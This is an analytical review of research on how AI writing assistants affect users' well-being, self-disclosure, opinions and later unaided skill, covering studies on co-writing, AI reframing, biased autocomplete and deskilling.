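Participants who accepted a larger share of suggestions felt less ownership of the text and less control over it. The correlation with one measure of ownership was −0.43, fairly strong for a study of this kind. The share accepted was not significantly related to changes in well-being. Both findings are correlational, so people who cared less about the letter may have accepted more suggestions. Still, the findings don't support the idea that more AI text makes people feel better.

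Participants' comments fit the distinction between asking questions and supplying words. Twelve percent of the scaffolding group said the assistant made them think more deeply, compared with 2 percent of the co-writing group. Thirteen percent of the co-writing group said it interrupted their train of thought, compared with 6 percent of the scaffolding group. One participant had something in mind to say, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing". Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study of opinion writing described much the same interruption.

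The biggest limitation of Bui and colleagues' experiment is that nobody wrote without AI, so participants might have improved just as much by themselves. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*, a review of earlier experiments, found that gratitude exercises were among those with the most consistent benefits, although the reviewers rated every study's quality as poor or fair. Suppose writing alone would have raised positive feelings by 3 points, while co-writing raised them by 2 and scaffolding by 1. People would then have felt better in every group, and best with co-writing, even though both kinds of AI had made the exercise less effective.

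### How much people reveal

In an experiment described in *The Effects of Self-Disclosing in Writing with AI Writing Assistants*, Mansour, Amir and Levontin (2025) found no difference in positive or negative feelings between people who wrote about themselves with AI and people who did so without it. They had expected the people using AI to have fewer positive feelings and more negative ones. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there wasn't one.

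They did find that texts containing the AI's words disclosed less about the writer. This may be because the model lacks the writer's private details, so its sentences are more general than the ones they replace. The experimenters also didn't control who accepted the AI's words, so people who didn't want to reveal much may have been more willing to accept them.

Bui and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in disclosure between scaffolding and co-writing. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because both of their groups had AI and the co-writing group used little of its text. Their measure may also have missed differences. A language model scored each text from 1 to 3 for how much personal information it revealed, and both groups averaged 2.92, so neither could have scored much higher.

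If people do reveal less when they use AI's words, their mood might not show it for some time. According to the inhibition theory, people benefit when they stop hiding something, but the 1983 students felt worse on the evenings they did so. A writer who accepted a bland sentence in place of a painful one could feel fine that night and miss the later benefit.

### Reading an AI's version of one's own distress

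Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied a tool that automates cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which people learn to replace unhelpful interpretations with more balanced ones. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o looked for distorted thinking in each account, challenged it, and rewrote the account in the first person. Participants saw only the finished version.

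After reading it, 21 of the 28 felt their emotions less intensely, and 17 reported fewer negative feelings. Positive feelings barely changed on average. Participants also rated how well the text represented them and how much it felt like their own, both before and after the AI rewrote it:

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Average change after AI rewriting |
|---|---|
| Matches the person I want to be | +0.61 |
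| Matches the person I am now | −1.29 |
| Feels like my own text | −1.93 |

The relief may have had little to do with the AI. Yang and colleagues took their "before" measurement just after participants had written about something stressful, and people typically feel worse right after expressive writing. Some of that distress would probably have faded anyway, and the study had no comparison group that waited or reread what they had written.

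The interviews are more useful because they show how the same tool could both help and intrude. One participant had never considered whether a past relationship was beneficial until the AI used that word. Another liked the word "often" because it captured a grey area that an absolute statement would have missed. A third said that writing demanded both feeling something and working out how to phrase it, and found it easier to reflect once the AI had done the phrasing. These responses are a good argument for borrowing words from AI, at least after writing one's own account, as everyone in this study had.

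Some participants saw the rewritten text as an "aspired self", a more confident or capable version of themselves. One said it gave them a clearer picture of who they wanted to be. Others found this version discouraging because they couldn't take the steps it described. A participant whose visa status kept him from visiting his family dismissed a sentence about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk".

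Some of the strongest objections were to the first-person voice. One participant wanted to ask the AI, "Why are you trying to be me?" when it wrote about solutions as though she had already chosen them. Another rejected a sentence committing them to embracing their identity because they didn't feel confident enough to say it. Several would have accepted the same encouragement more readily from a voice that addressed them as "you". If a friend tells Ruth "you'll find ways to see your father", she is free to disagree, but if the AI writes "I'll find ways to see my father", she has to notice that she hasn't decided this yet.

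Reframing can also remove what the writer most wanted to say. One participant had described every worry and setback in a stressful experience, and the AI turned her account into a story with a happy ending. She said it "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". If expressive writing works through exposure, she may have needed to spend time on those parts.

### Chatbots that reply

People can also express their feelings in their own words and have a chatbot respond. At Singapore Management University, Meilan Hu and colleagues had 150 students describe a frustrating experience in two ways, a week apart and in random order. In one session they wrote in a Word document for ten minutes, and in the other they talked to a chatbot as if texting a friend (Dolan, 2024, *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*). The chatbot was Snapchat's My AI, according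 to Singapore Management University's *When No One's Around to Listen*.

Students reported less anger, fear and frustration after using the chatbot than after writing in the document. Sadness, stress, loneliness and the sense of having support didn't differ significantly. Hu and colleagues think the chatbot's immediate, personal replies made students feel understood.

But the researchers asked about feelings straight after each session, when people who have written about something upsetting often feel worse. The chatbot could have soothed students more that day even if writing alone would have helped them more a month later. A single ten-minute session is also much shorter than the usual course of expressive writing. The experiment can't show whether sympathetic replies were necessary, either. In *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, people rated a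 chatbot that only asked questions about their stress roughly as highly as one that also offered advice or comfort.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, a study of longer-term use, reports that self-esteem fell after regular friendly conversations with AI and rose after journaling. This finding needs replication because it came from an exploratory analysis and no other emotional outcome differed.

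The largest reported benefits come from *AI-Enhanced Versus Clinician-Guided Expressive Writing for Improving Psychological Well-Being in Cancer Survivors* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 120 cancer survivors to four weeks of expressive writing with AI support, the same with a clinician's guidance, or usual care. Compared with usual care, depression fell by d = 0.92 with AI and 0.98 with a clinician, and anxiety by 0.59 and 0.66. Clinician guidance reduced fear that the cancer would progress more than AI support did. Participants said the AI was accessible and carried less stigma, but they valued the clinicians' empathy.

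These effects are several times larger than those usually found for expressive writing. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of expressive writing* (2023) found some benefits for people with cancer, but not necessarily for anxiety or depression, and *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* found no significant effect on negative mood. The AI support may explain the larger effects, or the survivors may have benefited from regular attention and from expecting to improve, both of which usual care would have provided less of. About 37 people per group finished the trial, so the true effect on depression could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4. Nobody in the trial wrote without AI support, so it shows that a programme of writing and AI support can help cancer survivors, but not what the AI added to the writing.

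### Feeling better and understanding oneself better

People can feel better because they have understood something or because they have stopped thinking about it. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study were less distressed after reading accounts that they rated as less accurate descriptions of who they were at the time. Those accounts may have helped them see a real possibility for change, but relief alone can't show whether they understood themselves better.

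Some people report gaining insight from emotional writing. One of Pennebaker and Beall's students said writing about her emotions "helped me understand how I felt and why", and some of Bui and colleagues' participants said questions made them think more deeply. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management* describes a study in which people felt they understood their stress better after talking to a chatbot that explained its reasoning. These reports come closer to measuring self-knowledge than mood ratings do, but people can be confident in wrong explanations of themselves.

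Some researchers have measured writing's effects on thinking without relying on such impressions. *Leisure Activities*, a review of activities that may protect the mind, describes two experiments by Klein and Boals in which students who wrote expressively later did better on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one of the experiments, students who wrote about a bad experience also had fewer intrusive thoughts than those who wrote about a good experience or a neutral topic. These results are evidence that writing can do more than change mood, but someone who thinks more clearly may still be mistaken about what she feels.

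People's predictions about their own feelings would provide a better test. Researchers could randomly assign people facing a major change to write about it alone, answer an AI's questions about it, accept words an AI suggests, read an AI's reframing of their account, or write about something trivial. They would then predict how they would feel in particular situations over the next few months, and report how they felt when those situations arose. Strangers who knew the basic facts would make predictions too, because some feelings are easy to guess, such as a daughter missing her father. If the AI groups felt better straight after writing but predicted their feelings no better than strangers did, writing with AI would have comforted them without improving their self-knowledge. Ruth, for instance, could predict how she would feel on the first Sunday when she is too far away to drive to her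 father's house, and compare her prediction with how she felt that day.

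## How AI suggestions change the writer's opinions

There is no independent record of Ruth's reasons for wanting the job, so it is hard to tell whether a model has changed them. Opinions on public questions are easier to study because researchers can randomly assign people to writing assistants that take different sides, then ask the participants what they think afterward.

### Writing about social media with a biased assistant

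This line of research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 adults in the United States to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others wrote with the kind of GPT-3 autocomplete that Bhat and colleagues later used in their interviews. Hidden instructions made it suggest text arguing that social media is either good or bad for society.

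The assistant changed what people wrote. Independent judges labelled each sentence, and people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was largest among the fastest writers, so some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But the effect was still d = 0.34 among those who spent four to six minutes on the post, compared with 0.5 overall.

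In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of participants who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The shift in opinion was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. At d = 0.22, there is about a 56 percent chance that a randomly chosen person from the favourable group has a more positive opinion than a randomly chosen person who wrote alone.

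Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. Since participants were randomly assigned, the groups' actual earlier opinions should have been about the same on average. Yet their recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant, presumably in the direction of its view. If so, the assistant changed what people remembered thinking as well as what they thought. Someone whose opinion moves by 0.2 standard deviations, and whose memory of her old opinion moves by 0.14, will notice less than a third of the change. This is one small difference, and the researchers mention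 it only as a flaw in their measure. But it resembles what happened when Zindulka and colleagues' participants mistook an AI's ideas for their own.

### Five more topics and a comparison with plain text

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people that addressed several of these weaknesses. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Again, participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't recognise its bias or its influence on them.

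*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant. The survey afterwards included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

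In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI assistant took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. Participants who wrote with the assistant shifted from those opinions towards the AI's, while those who wrote alone didn't shift.

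Participants rated their opinions from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who saw the biased suggestions ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who didn't. The average would differ by this much if nearly half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning towards yes. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

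The assistant also influenced people more than the list of arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that it works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. A preprint of the same research, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, claims only that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. The preprint's claim is safer because people read the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions appeared while they were deciding what to say next. An argument might be more persuasive at that moment even if the writer never uses it.

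Dolan reports that opinions moved toward the AI's position even among the roughly 30 percent of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested text. Because these participants selected themselves, comparing them with people who wrote alone is less reliable than comparing whole groups. But the self-selection probably makes the result more impressive. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened here, the people who accepted nothing would have started further from the AI's position than average, yet they still ended up closer to it than people who wrote alone.

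### How writing something can change what the writer believes

Psychologists had several explanations for this kind of change long before AI could write. Suppose Ruth mildly opposes fracking and uses an AI assistant to help her write three sentences about the jobs fracking creates.

A writer who opposes fracking might notice that she has argued for it, and find that uncomfortable. The essay is finished, so the easiest way to end the discomfort is to decide that fracking isn't so bad. This discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, can lead people to believe what they have said.

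Alternatively, the writer might have no firm opinion for the essay to conflict with. When the survey asks what she thinks, she infers her opinion from her own behaviour, much as a stranger would. She has just written three sentences in favour, so she supposes she must be in favour. Daryl Bem called this self-perception. People in choice blindness experiments who explained why they had picked a photograph they hadn't picked may have been doing something similar.

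The remaining explanation is biased scanning, which doesn't require Ruth to feel discomfort or infer anything about herself. To write about jobs, she searches her memory for examples and recalls a cousin who earned good money on a drilling site. She doesn't search for examples of polluted water. When she reaches the survey a few minutes later, the cousin comes to mind first. She weighs her reasons honestly, but most of the ones she can think of favor drilling.

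Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't establish which of these happened. Other research has weakened the case for dissonance. If people change their minds to escape discomfort, they should change them more when they chose to write the essay, because someone who had no choice can blame the experimenter. Researchers in 39 laboratories tested this with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays against their own views. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports that emphasising the choice made no significant difference to participants' attitudes. But those who argued against their own view did shift towards the position they argued for, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, one of the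 researchers says this shift tends to support the core of dissonance theory, while another says the results cast doubt on this kind of experiment as evidence for it. Either way, writing in favour of a position can change people's attitudes even without AI.

The 2026 experiments rule out the idea that people come to believe only the sentences they accept from the assistant. All three explanations remain possible, because someone who rejects a suggestion may still write about its topic in her own words, as some of Bhat and colleagues' participants did.

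Telling people about the assistant's bias after they had written didn't move their opinions back. If Ruth infers her opinion from her essay, it should have, because learning about the bias makes the essay weaker evidence of what she thinks. Biased scanning fits the result better, because Ruth's memory of her cousin is real and comes to mind just as easily after she hears about the bias. This is only a hint, since participants may not have connected the message with their own essays.

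A better test would add a step between the essay and the survey. Some participants would list reasons for the other side, which should undo biased scanning. Others would see which of their sentences had come from the AI or followed one of its suggestions, which should undo self-perception. If neither step reduced the change in opinion, dissonance would again look like a more likely explanation.

### Why the warnings may have failed

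Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions. The researchers had expected the warnings to help because similar ones have worked against misinformation.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found that biased search rankings shifted people's voting preferences by 39.0 percent. An alert about the bias cut the shift to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed one cut it to 13.8 percent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot correcting misconceptions about economics persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

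The difference may arise partly because some warnings are easier to act on. Someone who hears that a search page favours one candidate can scroll down, and someone arguing with a chatbot can refuse to believe it, because the suspect material is separate from their own thoughts. A writer who has used an assistant for five minutes has no record of what she would have thought without it, so knowing that the suggestions leaned to one side doesn't tell her how far they moved her. If this is right, a warning beside each suggestion, or an argument for the other side, might work better than a general notice. Williams-Ceci also suspects that people may need help at the moment the suggestion appears.

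### Judgments that drift with repeated use

Participants in the writing experiments used a biased assistant once, but some earlier experiments on simpler judgments show what can happen over hundreds of encounters. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder. A first group of 50 people called 53 percent of the sets sad, a slight bias. The researchers trained an AI on those answers, and it classified 65 percent of new sets as sad. Because the human answers were inconsistent, the AI could improve its predictions by using the small bias they shared.

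Fifty new participants then worked with this AI for 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change their mind. Working alone, they had called 49.9 percent of the sets sad. In the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, this rose to 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4 percent by the last block. They had learned the AI's bias and couldn't have been copying, because they hadn't yet seen its answer for that set.

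People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased than the AI's. Participants also drifted less, reaching 55.3 percent, when Glickman and Sharot told them that the AI's answers came from another person.

The same process can improve judgment. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm, again measured on answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm increased their bias by a comparable amount relative to their starting level. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated the biased algorithm's influence.

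A popular precaution is to write down one's own thoughts before turning to AI. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he does this so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. Answering first protects a person's answer from the suggestion that follows it, but Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first every time, and the AI's earlier answers still shaped their later ones.

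The drift may also continue after people stop using the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated medical classification task with a biased AI and kept making its errors when they continued without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that a warning reduced this effect in a similar task. Both studies tested people soon after they had used the AI, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows how long the amplified bias lasts.

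Judging faces or tissue samples is very different from deciding what one thinks about the death penalty. Participants saw far more examples than a writer sees suggestions, had little reason to defend their earlier answers, and wrote nothing. But if people can absorb a bias without putting anything into words, self-persuasion through writing may be only part of how writing with AI changes their opinions.

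### Assistants that nobody built to be biased

One objection to the autocomplete experiments is that the researchers built the assistants to take sides. When Jakesch and colleagues gave GPT-3 a single hidden instruction at the start, it tended to follow the writer's opinion whenever she argued strongly against the assigned view, so they inserted a second instruction just before her latest sentence. An ordinary assistant without such instructions might mostly continue in whatever direction the writer has chosen.

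AI phrasing could change a writer's opinion by making it stronger. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Then Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced a version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Nobody told the models to be biased. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were small.

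Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions, on a 100-point scale. The writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make their views look more extreme. Yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

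The researchers didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions became more extreme. All three theories of self-persuasion suggest they could have, since the writers had endorsed a firmer statement of their view than the one they wrote. But the writers had put their opinions into words before they saw the AI's version, and that may have kept those opinions from shifting.

Glickman and Sharot offer more direct evidence that an ordinary AI product can shift judgments. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the images showed white men. After looking at these images, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 percent of trials, up from 32 percent. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

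The autocomplete experiments show how much a biased assistant can change a writer's opinions, but they probably overstate the effect of a typical assistant on a typical topic. They are most relevant when a company or government has deliberately biased the assistant, or when a model is biased without anyone intending it.

### How long a shift lasts

Jakesch and colleagues thought the change they caused was probably temporary, but neither they nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested people again weeks later. The closest evidence on how long such changes last comes from experiments in which an AI openly argued with people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the effect fell from 12.9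 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months, about 15 percent of its original size.

The effect of co-writing on the writer's opinions could fade faster, because the suggestions are short and the writer may barely notice them. It could also fade more slowly, because people remember what they write better than what they read and may later mistake the AI's idea for their own.

Regular use matters more than a single session. Suppose each use moves an opinion by s in the same direction, and a share r of any existing shift survives until the next use. Just after each use, the total shift eventually settles at

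$$\frac{s}{1-r}$$

If 40 percent of the shift remains after a month and the person writes about the topic monthly, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of one session. If she writes weekly and the shift fades at the same rate, about 81 percent remains between sessions and the total reaches roughly five times the effect of one session. The weekly figure is surely too high, because the tenth suggestion about jobs and fracking won't move anyone as much as the first. Still, because the shifts can add up, a small effect in one short session could matter for someone who uses the same assistant all the time.

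A change in a survey answer may also have little effect on what people do. Someone whose opinion on fracking shifts by half a point may still vote the same way. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Telling people facts about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but in one study it was the least effective way to get them to sign a petition.

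### Persuasion and weakened judgment

People also change their minds because they have come across a good argument, which is a proper use of judgment. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. If those points made the participant more critical of social media, that is no more worrying than if a friend had raised them.

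The two assistants in the 2023 experiment moved people's opinions in opposite directions, but this doesn't show that people judged badly, because each group saw mostly one side's reasons. A juror who has heard only the prosecution can sensibly lean towards a guilty verdict, but she should lean less if she knows that the defence is still to come. The most revealing participants are therefore those in the 2026 experiments who were warned that the suggestions were one-sided. Their opinions moved as far as everyone else's. They had no reason to ignore the suggestions completely, since an argument from a biased source can still be sound. But they should have allowed for the arguments they hadn't seen, and on average there was no sign that they did.

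Checking whether people respond to the quality of what they read is another way to tell persuasion from poor judgment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But some of those persuaders were human, and making more claims was associated with more persuasion for them too. The results therefore don't show that AI in particular makes people worse at judging what they read.

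Researchers need to run a version of this test for co-writing. They could give everyone an assistant that argues for the same position, but randomly assign whether it suggests strong or weak arguments. If writers weigh the suggestions they accept, strong arguments should change their opinions much more than weak ones. If both change opinions equally, writers are being influenced by the suggestions while using little judgment about them.

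Even that result would describe only one occasion. To show that judgment itself had weakened, researchers would have to take the assistant away and find that regular users had become worse at weighing new arguments on topics the assistant had never mentioned. None of these experiments tested that. In the nearest result, Glickman and Sharot's, people's unaided answers got worse after they worked with a biased algorithm and better after they worked with an accurate one. The researchers could tell which had happened because the task used moving dots, which they could count. They would have no such count for checking an opinion about the death penalty or Ruth's opinion of her present employer.

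## What people can do, and think they can do, after using AI

To find out whether AI leaves people less capable, researchers usually take the assistant away and give everyone a test with right answers. They have done this with fractions, reading passages, technical topics and cover letters, but hardly ever with people's thinking about their own lives. People may score low on such a test because they have lost a skill they used to have, because they learned less than they would have by practising alone, or because they didn't bother to use a skill they still have. Losing an existing skill is the most worrying of these and the hardest to demonstrate.

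### Fractions after the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one immediately. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The session took about 13 minutes, so those with the assistant had it for roughly ten.

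On those last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent and the control group 74 percent (d = 0.45). The AI group also skipped more of them (20 percent compared with 11 percent). Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

The researchers point out a flaw in this first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would miss that cutoff working alone but meet it if GPT-5 supplied the answers. The cutoff removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group and the measured gap was probably too large.

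The second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone on three easy problems before anyone had help, and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent (d = 0.20). The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After five questions with AI, people solved 76 percent of the final three and skipped 8 percent. Those who had worked alone solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

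The drop in unaided performance appeared in all three experiments, and the extra giving up appeared clearly in two. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, which makes ordinary work feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. But people may simply have been annoyed at losing a very good assistant in the middle of a task, and their payment didn't depend on their answers. In the second experiment the control group lost a sidebar too, but theirs only showed solutions they had already seen. Because the test followed immediately, the experiments can't show whether the effect would have lasted through a short break, let alone a week.

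### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used it.

| Group | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Reported not using AI | 12% | 89% | 7% |
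| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and the groups had scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start. But in the table, the people who ignored the AI solved 89 percent of the problems, against 77 percent for the control group, although they had no more help. They were probably better at fractions, or keener, in a way that three easy problems didn't pick up. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less keen from the start.

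The random assignment still allows a rough estimate of what using the AI did. If having it available made no difference to the 12 percent who ignored it, then the whole 6-point gap came from the other 88 percent:

$$\frac{0.71 - 0.77}{0.88} \approx -0.07$$

Using the assistant therefore lowered unaided performance by about 7 percentage points on average. The experiment can't divide that figure between answers and hints.

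Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, came closer to doing so. They had 704 British adults practise fractions and then take a six-question test alone. Participants knew from the start that the test would be unaided. The basic assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it, which fewer than 40 percent of its users ever did. People who had practised with this assistant got 62 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who had practised without it. The difference was not significant, but the plausible range runs from a substantial loss to a modest gain.

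Those who did ask tended to do worse. For every additional 10 percentage points of practice problems they handed to the AI, their odds of solving a test question were 32 percent lower. A 65 percent chance, for example, would become about 56 percent. This is again a correlation. People who felt less confident about fractions asked for more answers, though the link remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence.

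Maier and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to see a short note after each problem about how much of the work the AI had done and what that meant for their practice. These participants asked for fewer complete answers and had about 1.5 times the odds of solving each test question. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they can do afterwards. It still isn't strong, because the 95 percent range (0.98 to 2.33) just includes no effect, and the notes may also have made people concentrate harder. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked the AI for much of it. They used the AI less, but their test scores didn't improve.

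### Tests given days or weeks later

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) followed roughly 1,000 high-school students who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better during practice than those without GPT-4, but 17 percent worse on the exam they then took without it. A version of GPT-4 that offered hints largely prevented the loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by André Barcaui in which 120 students studied with a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

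Forty-five days is long enough to call the difference lasting. But these students were learning something new, and those who used AI most likely learned less of it in the first place, without necessarily becoming worse at learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments by Bastani and by Liu don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. Likewise, a person who let AI word her thoughts about one job offer might never understand that offer as well as she otherwise would have, but still be fully able to think through the next one.

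The most relevant delayed test, which involved writing, points the other way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it, with proctors watching. Only half the labs allowed AI. Students then took a test alone, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again alone.

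Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later. Graders also rated their second essays, written unaided, 0.24 standard deviations higher. These students had spent less of their study time writing and more reading and searching, and had most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts.

Time spent working may partly explain why Contractor and Reyes's results differ from those of the more negative studies. When students decide how long to work, those with AI can learn less just because they stop sooner, much as Fourie predicts for writers who are given a draft. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone up to 35 minutes, and the two groups spent about the same time.

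Delegating the essay itself seems to have been less useful. Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users by their chat records and found that students who had AI do the writing submitted better essays on the day but had no such advantage a week later. Only 9 percent of users, perhaps seven people, were in this group. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers, help from ChatGPT similarly raised essay scores without any detectable difference in what people learned.

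### What a cover letter can teach

In Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, people who practised with AI later wrote better without it (d = 0.38, and 0.41 a day later). This may be compatible with Liu's apparently opposite result, because a rewritten cover letter shows more of the method than the answer to a fraction problem does. GPT-5's answer to a fraction problem can be a single number, from which the learner can learn almost nothing about how to solve the next one. With a rewritten cover letter, the whole method is visible, since anyone can see that the letter is shorter, has bullet points, and ends with the request.

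Lira and colleagues tested this idea in a further experiment with 2,003 people. Some practised rewriting a letter alone, some practised with the AI tool, and some only looked at a letter the tool had rewritten, which they couldn't edit. Those who only looked did better on the later test than those who had practised alone (d = 0.37), and as well as those who had used the tool. Their advantage over those who had practised alone was about the same size a day later.

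The quality of the example appears to matter. In another experiment, with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI then wrote better letters unaided than those who searched Google for examples and tips (d = 0.46). They also wrote better letters than those who received personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience (d = 0.20), although raters choosing whom to interview picked the two groups' letters equally often. Yet of 150 people shown the design of the original experiment, 65 percent predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

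Lira and colleagues explain all this with a simple model, in which skill depends on how much effort people make and on how good their learning environment is, including the examples they see. AI can reduce the effort and improve the environment at the same time. One way to write the idea down is

$$\text{skill gained} = e \times r$$

where e is effort and r is how much a person learns per unit of effort. If AI cuts effort to a fraction f, people come out ahead when it multiplies r by more than 1/f.

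How much more efficiently people with AI had to learn to match those without it depends on how effort is measured. In the original experiment, they made 26 percent as many keystrokes, so they had to learn nearly four times as much per keystroke. But they spent 89 percent as long on the task, so learning 12 percent more per minute was enough. Keystrokes can't be the right measure, because people who only looked at an example typed nothing and still learned. They must have been doing something useful while they read.

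This result counts against judging how much a writer has thought by how much she has typed. It doesn't contradict the generation effect, the finding that people remember their own words better, because participants were tested on applying five principles to a new letter, not on remembering an old one. GPT-4o also scored the letters by how well they followed the principles that the AI tool was built to apply. Human ratings agreed with those scores fairly well (a correlation of 0.70), so the improvement was real, but it was in following a format.

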